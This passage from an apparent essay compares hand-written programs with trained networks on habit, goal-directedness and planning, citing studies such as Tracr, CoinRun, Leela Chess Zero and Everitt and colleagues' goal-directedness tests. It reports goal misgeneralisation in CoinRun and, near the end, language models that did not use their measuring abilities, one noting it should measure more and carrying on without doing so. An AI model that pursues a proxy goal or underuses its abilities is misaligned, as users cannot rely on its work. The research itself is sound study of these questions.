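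On average, about 63% of single changes made a program fail at least one test. This figure can't fairly be compared with the tiny effect of removing one weight, because the parts differ greatly in relative size. One line is about 3% of the 34-line sorting program, while one weight is about one seventy-millionth of Pythia-70m. The measures also differ, because a test is passed or failed and a loss can rise by any amount. The two experiments support only the modest claim that removing one small part usually does a dense network almost no harm, while the harm to a program depends heavily on which part is removed, and surprisingly often there is none.

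### Deliberate change

KataGo has been repaired in both ways. The hand-written rule against the first trick forbade passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, so no opponent, even an unforeseen one, could make KataGo lose by passing too early. KataGo remained about as strong as before, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the version without the rule. The ring strategy is harder to block with a rule because the error lies in how KataGo judges a whole position, not in a single move. Retraining was the natural remedy, and it taught KataGo to resist the rings it had met in training but not close variants of them.

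Written rules are easy to add one at a time, but problems arise as they accumulate. Minsky notes that when an expert system fails, its programmer adds another rule, and each new rule is more likely than the last to interact with the others unexpectedly. If someone wrote the courier as a list of such rules, the first might be "if the parcel is to the right, step right". The courier gets stuck at a wall, so the programmer adds "if the square on the right is blocked, step left". The courier steps left from the wall, finds the parcel to its right and the way open, steps back, and repeats this forever. Each rule is sensible by itself. Ten rules make 45 pairs that could clash, and 300 rules make 44,850. Courier A avoids this problem because it uses one short procedure instead of all those rules, not merely because a person wrote it.

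In a network, it is hard to find what to change. Minsky called this opacity and considered it the most serious limitation, because nothing outside the network can access the knowledge in its numbers. He also held that giving a network a new function would generally mean changing all its weights. Developers now routinely make such changes by training a finished network further, without starting again from random weights. But they have to test the result afterwards, as with courier B and the empty box.

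Code can also improve through changes that nobody designed. Schulte and colleagues planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 harmless variants of each, without using any test that could detect the bug. For eight of the programs, at least one variant repaired the bug.

### Adapting during use

A network with frozen weights can still change its behaviour during a run. A language model, for example, can pick up a task from its input alone, which is called in-context learning. Suppose a user writes that "plin" means 7 and "plin plin" means 14, then asks what "plin plin plin" means. A model that answers 21 has applied a newly invented rule without any change to its weights. It holds what it has picked up only in the numbers its layers compute from that text.

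*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, traces how a small transformer trained on Python code closes a quotation. In Python, quoted text that opens with a single quotation mark has to close with a single one, and likewise for double marks. One unit in an early layer of the network responds to either kind of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the network later predicts the closing mark, a component called an attention head uses the first unit to find where the quotation opened and copies the value of the second unit from there. The weights therefore store a procedure for finding and copying the type of mark, while the mark the network produces depends on the text.

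The same study describes a transformer that tracks the type of a variable in code. If the code sets a variable called "current" to an empty set, one attention head copies the name "current" to the position where the set appears. When "current" appears again, a second head uses the name to find that position and retrieves the type. A program does much the same when it assigns a value to a variable and looks it up later.

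Engineered programs can also adapt without a change to their stored instructions. Courier A does so whenever it redraws its map, and an interpreter, a program that carries out other programs, can follow instructions written after it was finished. But the author of an ordinary program must decide in advance which facts can vary and in what format they arrive, so courier A needed a new line of code before an empty box could affect its behaviour. A language model steering the courier could receive that news as a sentence, though we would have to test whether it then stayed at home. Courier B was also trained, but it has no way to receive a message.

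### Density or learning?

Courier A is hand-written and modular, while courier B is trained and dense, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. A few studies keep the medium the same and vary one thing at a time, or nearly so.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a written program into the weights of a transformer. At each point in a string of letters, one of their programs computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one layer marks each letter as 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, and an attention head averages the marks so far. The compiler reserves a separate set of directions for each variable throughout the network.

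Storing behaviour as weights does not in itself make a network opaque. Tracr compiles a program into transformer weights without any training, and the resulting network is as orderly as its source code. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to read compiled weights and write out the program behind them. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and over 70% of the programs it wrote behaved the same as the originals.

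Compiled networks also have a limitation that comes from being networks. The compiler must be given every possible input symbol and the maximum input length in advance, so a compiled sorting program can't handle a longer list than its author allowed for, just as courier B can't handle a larger grid. Courier A avoids such limits because it runs as ordinary code, where a loop can continue until it has processed all the data.

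Lindner and colleagues then compressed the letter-counting network, which used 14 numbers for each position in the text, by having gradient descent find a way to fit these into fewer. Six were enough for practically the same performance. With eight, the network kept the most important variables in largely separate directions, stopped encoding letters irrelevant to the task, and stored the codes for position in shared space. A compressed sorting network stayed almost perfectly accurate but encoded one of its variables as a single number, where the compiler had used a separate unit for each possible value. Storage became less orderly with hardly any change in behaviour. The experiment doesn't show whether the lack of room or the gradient descent caused this, because it introduced both together.

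*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks, neither written by hand. Each takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so each draws only one picture, a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked and an evolutionary procedure altered and enlarged the networks that drew them. The researchers gave the second network the same arrangement of layers and random starting weights, then used gradient descent to train it to copy the finished skull, and the two pictures look identical.

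Both networks produce the same picture, which covers every input they can receive, so no test of behaviour could distinguish them, but they differ greatly inside. The evolved network represents the skull's left-right symmetry early on and uses it for both halves, while the copy is a patchwork in which the symmetry appears only at the very end. When the researchers varied single weights in the evolved network, the mouth opened or an eye winked, but doing the same to the copy produced meaningless distortions.

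Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation fractured and entangled because what should be one piece of knowledge is split into several disconnected pieces, and these interfere with unrelated ones. They compare it to spaghetti code, the tangle of special cases and copied passages that human programmers sometimes write. Comparing the evolved network with its copy shows that a network can acquire orderly storage without anyone designing it, but doesn't settle what produced the order. The evolved network grew from a small one, people chose its ancestors, and it had no fixed target. Any of these might have been decisive. The evidence also comes from only a handful of pictures. For language models, Kumar and colleagues cite GPT-3, which added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but miscounted the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. That result rests on three trials of each question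 on a model from 2020, and they acknowledge that such signs fade in larger models.

The sparse transformers better isolate the effect of density. During training, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights to zero after every step, until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest networks. They then looked for the smallest part of a network that could still do each of 20 simple tasks. In a sparse network, this part was about one-sixteenth the size of the corresponding part of a dense network that predicted text equally well. The part that closes quotations has nine connections. Removing the few units involved in a task severely damaged performance on it, so a network organised this way also loses some of its protection against damage.

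Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked more narrowly whether one can describe what a single weight does. They had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "near verbs of speaking", and checked the rule on fresh text. In two networks with the same design and the same training stories, the rule held up for 9.6% of the nonzero weights in the sparse network and 1.5% in the dense one. Both were trained by gradient descent, so the difference in density explains the gap. Even in the sparse network, the rules failed for about nine in ten nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues also call their sparse networks extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

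Sparse storage didn't make the behaviour more reliable. One of the tasks was to close a list in Python with one bracket or, if the list lies inside another list, with two. A programmer would use a counter that goes up at each opening bracket and down at each closing one, which would work at any length. The sparse network instead averages over the tokens so far to get the share that are opening brackets, and predicts two closing brackets if that share is high enough. A list with one opening bracket among 10 tokens and a nested list with two among 20 both give a share of 0.1, so the network can't distinguish them by this measure. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the network would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense networks of similar ability failed on the same lists, so studying the sparse network had exposed a fault that they shared. The fault probably comes from training,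 where averaging must have worked well enough on most of the lists.

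## How training forms habits, and how a habit is told from a goal

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished habits from skills in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Reciting the alphabet is a habit, because each performance copies the last and needs little attention. Driving is a skill, since a driver has to notice and adjust to ice or the heavy brakes of a borrowed car, and what happens on one trip changes how she drives on the next. Ryle says of such a person, "The agent is still learning", a line that Kasirzadeh and McGeer quote.

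Victoria McGeer developed the distinction in 2018 by separating object-centred dispositions, such as fragility, from agent-centred abilities, which come from practice and fade without it. A glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it, while a pianist has to practise to learn to play and gets worse after stopping. Habits and skills are both agent-centred abilities, but different kinds of practice produce them. Drill produces habits by repeating one response until it becomes automatic. What Ryle calls training produces skills by adding criticism and examples, so that pupils learn to judge their own performance.

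A skilled climber can handle an indefinite variety of situations, and it is hard to believe that her brain already holds a response to each. Kasirzadeh and McGeer answer that it doesn't have to, because she keeps revising her skill as she uses it, so its wide range develops over time. This explanation is hard to apply to a network whose weights no longer change.

### Practice in machines

Kasirzadeh and McGeer argue that classical rule-based programs have only object-centred dispositions. A chess program that keeps losing to one strategy will go on losing to it, because its rules are as fixed as the molecular structure of a glass. Reinforcement learners, by contrast, get their abilities by acting and receiving feedback. Kasirzadeh and McGeer liken the simpler ones, such as networks that balance a pole, to creatures of habit, and place the more advanced ones, such as those that play Go, closer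 to skill.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer also find that these abilities differ from human ones in four respects. People acquire abilities in varied surroundings, with teachers who anticipate their mistakes, while a simple learner may pick up on features of its training data that nobody intended. Copying a trained network, however, transfers everything it has learned at once. The network needs no practice to maintain its performance. It doesn't get tired or distracted, but it may fail in conditions only slightly unlike its training, in ways people find hard to foresee. A driver soon gets used to driving on the other side of the road, whereas a network often needs further training for a comparable change. They conclude that the abilities of advanced learners are a third, "blended" kind.

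The point about maintenance does more damage to their classification than they allow. They grant that a physical duplicate of a pianist, assembled ready-made, would be able to play without ever having practised. So a history of practice can't be essential, and they fall back on the fact that living creatures lose abilities they don't use. But a frozen network loses nothing. By their own test its tendencies are as object-like as the fragility of a glass, even if a long course of practice produced them. The training process practised, and the network that came out of it doesn't. (Kenton and colleagues reached a similar verdict by another route when they counted the training process as an agent and the frozen policy, in general, as not.)

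A language model in use complicates this. If a command fails and the error message appears in its input, the model may try a different command, so an earlier performance does change a later one within that run. The change disappears when the run ends, unless the harness saves a note of it.

The argument about rule-based programs is weaker still. A programmer could have the chess program record its result with every opening and drop any opening that loses more than half its games. The program would then stop losing to at least some repeated tricks. It could fairly be called a learning system, but then the distinction is between systems that revise themselves and systems that don't, and both groups include hand-written programs and trained networks. Reinforcement learning also relies on an update rule that a programmer wrote.

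Training a network on a demanding task does not guarantee that it learns a skill. Go is demanding, yet the Go program KataGo repeatedly lost to the same tactic, which involved a ring of stones. To test whether a response depends on its outcome, researchers have to change the outcome and see whether the response changes.

### The outcome-devaluation test

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food pellets seems to press in order to get them. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of this devised by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson. The rat first learns to press the lever. Then, back in its home cage, it either eats pellets until it is full or is made sick by an injection after eating them. Finally, the experimenters return it to the lever and count how often it presses.

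No pellets arrive during this last phase, because a rat that tasted one after each press could learn afresh that pressing leads to something unpleasant. Without them, the rat can adjust its pressing only by combining its knowledge that pressing produces pellets with its present lack of interest in pellets. Rats with moderate training press less for food they no longer want than for food they still want, so their pressing is goal-directed. After extensive training, they keep pressing for the unwanted food, and psychologists call that a habit.

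The courier's empty box becomes a devaluation test only if the network's input shows that the box is empty. Suppose courier B's trainers add the parcel's worth to its input but set it to 1 in every training layout. Nothing in training would have taught the network to use that number. If the network later received a worth of 0 and fetched the parcel anyway, fetching it would meet the definition of a habit.

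### Stored values and planning

In 2005 the neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed a mechanism for the difference between habits and goal-directed actions. In their account, a habit relies on a stored value, a number that sums up how much reward an action has brought but not what the reward was. A goal-directed action relies on a model that records what each action leads to and what the results are worth now. Computer scientists call the first method model-free and the second model-based.

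For a single lever, the stored value $Q$ changes after every press by

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(r - Q)$$

where $r$ is the reward the press has just brought and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Take $\alpha = 0.1$ and a reward of 1, and start from zero. The first press raises $Q$ to 0.1, the second to 0.19, and $n$ presses raise it to $1 - 0.9^n$. After fifty presses it is about 0.995.

Now suppose the pellet becomes worthless and a second lever is worth 0.5. Each unrewarded press multiplies $Q$ by 0.9, so $Q$ is 0.53 after six presses and 0.48 after seven. The learner therefore makes seven useless presses before it prefers the second lever. A planner changes one entry in its model, the value of the pellet, and switches immediately.

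In Adams and Dickinson's test the contrast is sharper, because the rat gets sick in its home cage, where there is no lever. A learner with only stored values cannot connect the sickness with pressing. Its $Q$ falls during the test because no pellets come, but it falls just as fast for food that is still good. Such a learner would therefore press as much for spoiled food as for good food, while a planner would press less for the spoiled food from the start.

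By the same arithmetic, three unrewarded presses are enough to make the learner switch after ten rewarded ones. After twenty it takes six, and after fifty or fifty thousand it takes seven. Stored value soon reaches its ceiling, so it can't by itself explain why habits would keep growing stronger with long repetition. It also doesn't explain why briefly trained rats pass the test. To account for this, Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that planning and stored values run side by side, and that the one with the more certain estimates takes control. That tends to be the planner early on and the stored values after long experience.

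For tasks with several steps, Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give the fuller rule, known as Q-learning. It replaces $r$ by

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

which is the immediate reward plus the best stored value available in the next situation $s'$, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. Consider a courier that walks four squares down a corridor to its parcel. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the stored values of stepping forward, counted back from the parcel, are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Suppose the parcel becomes worthless, and suppose the courier learns as fast as it possibly can, with $\alpha = 1$. The first full trip corrects only the last of the four values. The second corrects the one before it, and the value at the starting square doesn't change until the fourth trip. Carvalho and colleagues put the general point this way: a local change in the world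 usually calls for a local change in a model, but it can upset stored values everywhere. In exchange, stored values are quick to use, because the learner looks up a number and doesn't have to simulate anything.

Carvalho and colleagues also describe a design that falls between the two, the successor representation. It stores, for each starting square, how often the courier can expect to visit every other square on its usual route, with later visits counting for less. It keeps the rewards separately and multiplies the two:

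$$V(s) = \sum_{\tilde{s}} M(s, \tilde{s})\, R(\tilde{s})$$

Here $M(s, \tilde{s})$ is the expected number of visits to square $\tilde{s}$ from square $s$, and $R(\tilde{s})$ is the reward there. If the parcel becomes worthless, one entry of $R$ changes and every value is correct immediately. But if a wall goes up across the corridor, the stored entries of $M$ are out of date and the courier has to relearn them. This courier would pass the devaluation test without planning. That test therefore covers only half of what goal-directed means here, and a full test must also change how the outcome is reached.

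### Habit as repetition without value

The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* notes that stored values fit the classic animal results well, since both involve responses driven by past rewards rather than current desires. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects that this doesn't match the traditional meaning of a habit, because model-free learning depends on reward throughout, while a habit is supposed to be independent of its outcome.

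The disagreement goes back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike. Under his law of effect, rewarded actions become more likely. Under his lesser-known law of exercise, which *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* describes, people tend to repeat what they have done before, whether or not it was rewarded. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig side with the law of exercise in *Habits without Values*. In their model, taking an action directly strengthens the habit, and the habit holds no estimate of what the action will bring.

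A related equation, which Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2021), in *Theory-Based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction*, used to follow people's toothbrushing, shows how different this is. Habit strength $H$ lies between 0 and 1. At each step it loses a small share of itself, and if the person performs the action in the presence of its cue, it also gains a share of the distance to 1. With an illustrative loss of 2% and a gain of 10%, the rule for an action performed every time is

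$$H \leftarrow H - 0.02H + 0.1(1 - H)$$

It has no reward term. Fifty presses bring $H$ to about 0.83, its ceiling at these settings. Seven more presses for a worthless pellet leave $H$ at 0.83, whereas the same seven presses reduced the stored value to 0.48. So each useless press weakens the habit if habits are stored values, but maintains it if habits come from repetition.

Zhang and colleagues tested their equation on volunteers who were trying to brush their teeth twice a day, using motion sensors on the toothbrushes. Over about three weeks, habit strength computed from past brushing predicted later brushing better than the volunteers' own ratings of their habits did. In the larger of the two studies, it also predicted better than a simple count of past brushing. These results support the idea that recent repetition matters, but they provide little evidence about the dispute over reward,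 because neither study removed the value of clean teeth to see whether brushing continued.

A language model's pre-training resembles Thorndike's law of exercise, because it strengthens whatever token came next in the text, regardless of whether writing it had good results, though the repeated actions are other people's. Reinforcement learning resembles his law of effect, because it strengthens rewarded actions, but the finished network may keep a tendency without storing the value of the rewards that produced it.

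Neither rule operates after the weights are frozen. The lever-presser above stopped after seven useless presses only because it was still learning. If it had been frozen at 0.995, it would have kept pressing forever. A frozen network can respond to the loss of a reward only if its input shows that the reward is gone and its training has left it able to use that information.

Programmers can also supply habits directly. To make simulated people more believable, Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 571 everyday habits from earlier research, each pairing a cue with an action. In their paper, *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, each simulated person has a selection of these habits, each with a strength, and a planner that uses a language model to imagine what each action would lead to. An arbiter adds habit strength and planned value after weighting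 each, and stress shifts weight towards habit. Suppose a habitual action has a strength of 0.9 and a planned value of 0.2, and the best alternative has no habit behind it and a planned value of 0.9. With a weight of 0.8 on planning and 0.2 on habit, the alternative wins by 0.72 to 0.34. If stress changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, the habit wins by 0.62 to 0.36. Anyone can open the file and delete one of these habits, as with the plans of the people in Smallville.

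### The trouble with inducing habits in people

The test works on rats, but long training has mostly failed to make people keep acting for an outcome that has lost its value. De Wit and colleagues published five failed attempts together. In one, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal at a signal to avoid an unpleasant shock to one wrist or the other. Some had two practice trials for each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist, and the students with more practice were no more likely than the others to keep pressing at the signal for that wrist.

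Two of the attempts repeated the only earlier successful experiment, a 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues in which people pressed keys for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. In the second repetition, one group made about 2,100 presses in a day and the other about 11,400 over three days. Both groups reduced their presses for the unwanted snack to a similar extent. When the experimenters then told them to respond only for the snack that still had value, they averaged about 22 presses for it and fewer than three for the other.

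The training may have been too short, since de Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average. The participants may also have formed habits but overridden them. Choice may matter too, since rats with two responses to choose from also stay goal-directed after long training. A more basic problem is that the test defines habits and goals as opposites. Someone who keeps responding may have a strong habit or may just be poor at acting on goals, and the behaviour looks the same either way. In line with this, *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* reports that people who used model-based learning were later more sensitive to devaluation, but it found no separate link for model-free learning.

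Other groups also failed to repeat Tricomi's result, and some drew the opposite conclusion, that one day of the task is enough to create a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that some responses that look habitual are goal-directed, since a person who has eaten plenty of crisps may still press to earn some for later. They used money in place of food and made the devalued outcome cost money. Among 107 students, longer training again made no difference, and most responded as people pursuing a goal would. Students who misunderstood the devaluation were more likely to appear habitual. People do show habits when they have to respond very quickly, but the same people act on their goals when they have more time.

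### Testing a language model

Experimenters can give identical copies of a language model different histories and look inside them, which they cannot do with animals. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes how a devaluation test on a language model would run. Two identical copies of a language-model agent first learn, through rewards, which response to give to each cue, one training briefly and the other at length. The experimenters then make one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without comment or by telling the agent. The agent gets no feedback during the test. Freezing its weights would not be enough to prevent new learning, because a language model can also learn from what appears in its input.

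An agent may keep responding for a worthless outcome for either of two reasons. It may know too little about which response earns which outcome. If so, it should respond this way after both short and long training, and do badly when questioned about the outcomes. Alternatively, its link from cue to response may be too strong. It should then respond this way only after long training, answer the questions correctly, and become sensitive to the outcome again when the link is disabled.

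Language models, unlike rats, are trained on text that describes habits, so an agent that persists in a behavior after long training may be imitating those descriptions. Schulz and Scheuber propose asking unrelated language models to predict the result beforehand, and discounting any match with the theory that those models predicted. They also propose testing a "told copy", which is given an account of the training but doesn't undergo it. If the told copy also persists, the result can't be attributed to practice.

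The human experiments suggest that experimenters should also check whether the agent has understood that the outcome is now worthless, and should word the task as earning something. The wording matters because an agent told to press whenever a blue light comes on may keep pressing out of obedience rather than habit. Stopping the model from writing out its reasoning before it responds would be a rough counterpart to rushing people.

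Schulz and Scheuber say that the design has not yet been run, so it offers only predictions. Disabling the link may be the hardest step, because it requires a network in which habit and planning occupy separate parts, and they need not be separate. Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, trained a single network to control a simulated robot in both ways. A small set of numbers, which they call the intention, feeds into the network. For habitual movement, the network draws these numbers at random from a fixed distribution that contains no information about any goal. For goal-directed movement, it searches for numbers that make its predictions match the goal. The same later layers turn either kind of intention into action, so disabling those layers would disable both kinds of movement.

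The nearest result that Schulz and Scheuber report comes from an earlier experiment by Schulz with sixteen pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but the rewards depended on the actions for only one of them. In all sixteen pairs, that copy later learned a new task faster. Repetition alone can't explain the difference, because both copies had repeated the same actions. But the experiment measured learning speed without devaluing the rewards or running a told copy, so it doesn't show whether either copy had formed a habit.

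### Shards

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and a co-author set out in *The shard theory of human values* (2022), makes the broader claim that training leaves many influences on decisions rather than a single goal. Each influence, or shard, is a piece of learned computation that past rewards have strengthened and that affects decisions when the situation resembles those in which the rewards came. On this view, shards compete or combine depending on the circumstances. Courier B might have one shard that pulls it towards a parcel a square or two away and another that keeps it to the right of any wall, and what looks like a wish for the parcel would be the usual balance between them.

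A shard isn't quite a habit, because Pope and his co-author allow shards to steer planning. A shard could therefore make a system respond sensibly when an outcome loses its value. The theory's distinctive prediction is about context. A courier with one stable goal should value the parcel equally beside a wall and in the open, while a courier made of shards might pursue it in one place and neglect it in the other.

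The original argument was mostly about people, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected to it on those grounds. He pointed out that twin studies find many human values to be partly heritable, which fits badly with a theory that derives them from simple inborn rewards and experience. Networks have no genes, so the objection doesn't apply to them directly, but a similar one does. In the coin problem that Levine describes, the encoding of the input determines which of two equally rewarded policies a linear network learns, so the history of rewards alone can't explain what a network learns.

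Shard theory's more serious weakness is its vagueness. With enough shards and enough freedom to say when each is active, one can redescribe any behaviour after the fact. The theory becomes testable when someone identifies the shards in a particular network in advance, specifies which situations trigger them, and predicts what the network will do when two of them conflict.

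## Whether trained networks plan or follow learned rules of thumb

Researchers have looked inside several trained networks to find out how they choose actions, and they mostly weigh two hypotheses. The first is that the network plans, meaning that it works out internally what different actions would lead to and picks one with a good result. This is also called look-ahead or search. The second is that the network combines many heuristics, or rules of thumb, each a local response that worked in training. Courier B might step right because it has traced a route around the wall, or because stepping right usually worked in training when a wall stood ahead.

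A courier that plans and one that follows rules would behave alike on familiar layouts but make different mistakes on new ones. Suppose the usual gap in the wall now opens into a dead end. The rule-follower walks in because the gap looks the same as before. The planner avoids the dead end if it can look far enough ahead, but it makes mistakes when the route is too long or its internal picture of the grid is inaccurate. Behaviour alone rarely shows whether a network is planning, since enough rules can imitate a planner on any set of layouts that researchers can test. The strongest studies therefore alter something inside the network and check whether its choice changes.

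### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

A language model that completes "226 − 68 =" correctly might be subtracting column by column, as children learn to, or might have memorised the answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found neither in the four models they studied. They used activation patching, which involves running a model on one sum and saving its activations, the numbers its layers compute for that input. They then ran the model on a different sum and overwrote one component's activations with the saved ones. If the answer shifted, that component mattered. In the later layers of Llama3-8B, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for correct arithmetic.

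Most of these units respond to a simple numerical pattern. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Such rules can combine to produce an exact answer. Suppose one rule adds a point to every result from 150 to 180, another to every result from 130 to 165, and a third to every result ending in 8. Only 158 gets all three points. The researchers matched 91% of the important units to such patterns.

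They then disabled all the units of one type at a time. Average accuracy on the sums that each type should help with fell by 29 percentage points, from 95%. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 relevant units in every layer left accuracy near zero. Sums that Llama3-8B got wrong had more applicable units, on average, than sums it got right, so a shortage of rules does not explain the errors. However, the units for the wrong sums gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

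One could object that a unit that detects results between 150 and 180 has already done a rough subtraction, and that combining rough answers is also an algorithm. But the school method works for numbers of any length. These models read every number up to a limit as a single token, which makes column-by-column subtraction hard to learn. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models that read digits separately might work differently.

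### CoinRun

The coin problem that Levine poses is a simplified form of an experiment by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained networks on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward. In training it always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the networks still dodged the enemies competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a network stays capable in new conditions but pursues something other than what earned the reward.

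Counting coins would have hidden the problem by suggesting partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. This small advantage may come just from avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also made the end wall permeable. The network reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. The training method also produces a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. A system that planned by these estimates would have stopped at the wall. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) suggests that the network's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

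Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the network to find coins anywhere.

"Move right" is a rule of thumb about where to go, but a network that follows it in CoinRun might still plan how to get there, for example by calculating each jump. An experiment with keys and chests bears more directly on planning. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, and training levels held twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues tested the network on levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. A planner trying to open chests would have skipped the half of the keys it didn't need.

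### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

The clearest evidence for planning comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that, like KataGo, combines a trained network with a hand-written search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies only the network that proposes moves, without the search. This network picks a move from one position in a single pass through 15 layers, yet it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

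The network holds separate activations for each of the 64 squares. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network plans, it should store information about the rook's arrival before the knight moves, and the researchers guessed that this information would be on h4. Across 22,500 puzzles, they replaced the network's activations with those from a slightly altered position, one square and one layer at a time. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations for the square where the player's second move would land had an effect equivalent to lowering the correct first move's probability from 50% to about 13%. Replacing those for the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, was equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

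They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. They then trained a probe, a small separate model that reads information out of a network's activations, which identified the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

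Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network failed, so they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela's look-ahead depends heavily on the position. The look-ahead can extend to seven moves and cover more than one line of play.

The same network may find a good move by look-ahead and still play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output had a different one. The signs of look-ahead were present in these puzzles too. The right move involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When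 the researchers pushed the network's activations away from that preference, it played the right move in 71.7% of these puzzles. The network's second output, which predicts who will win, rated the right move above the chosen one in 97.0% of cases.

So one network can both plan and follow rules of thumb, and the rules can override the planning. Nearly half of the lost solutions led to checkmate, many of them in two moves. Unlike the network's look-ahead, a hand-written program that checks every sequence of three turns (White, Black, White) is guaranteed to find a mate in two, and it will play the mate if it is programmed to.

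Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to find plans in the activations of a network trained to play the game. When they altered the plans, the network's behaviour changed. The plans appeared during training at the same time as the network's ability to benefit from extra computing time, as one would expect if it uses that time to search. Its method resembles a search that runs from both ends of a problem at once. Sandmann and colleagues also count a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues as evidence of planning in Sokoban.

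The network's training was model-free, but that term describes only the training, so the finished network may plan or may rely on stored values.

### Lack of ability or lack of a goal

A system that fails at a task may be unable to do better, or may be able to and not do it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including the one by MacDermott and colleagues, ignore this difference. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use the resources and abilities one has towards a given goal, and score it as

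$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R^* - R_0}$$

Here $R$ is the model's average result, $R_0$ is the result of acting at random, and $R^*$ is the result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. Suppose acting at random produces a 15 cm tower. A model that could build a 19 cm tower but builds a 17 cm one scores 0.5. A less capable model that can build only 17 cm, and does, scores 1.

The tasks used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. In the simplest task, it was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. To find $R^*$, the researchers first asked the model only to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors but always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. In other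 tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or actually build such towers while the program randomly changed a fifth of the model's actions and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. A final task combined measuring, dividing and building.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but continued without doing so. Three of its readings were 9.65, 10.17 and 10.29 cm, each with an error of about 1 cm, so their order was largely due to chance. Averaging four readings of each block would have halved the error.

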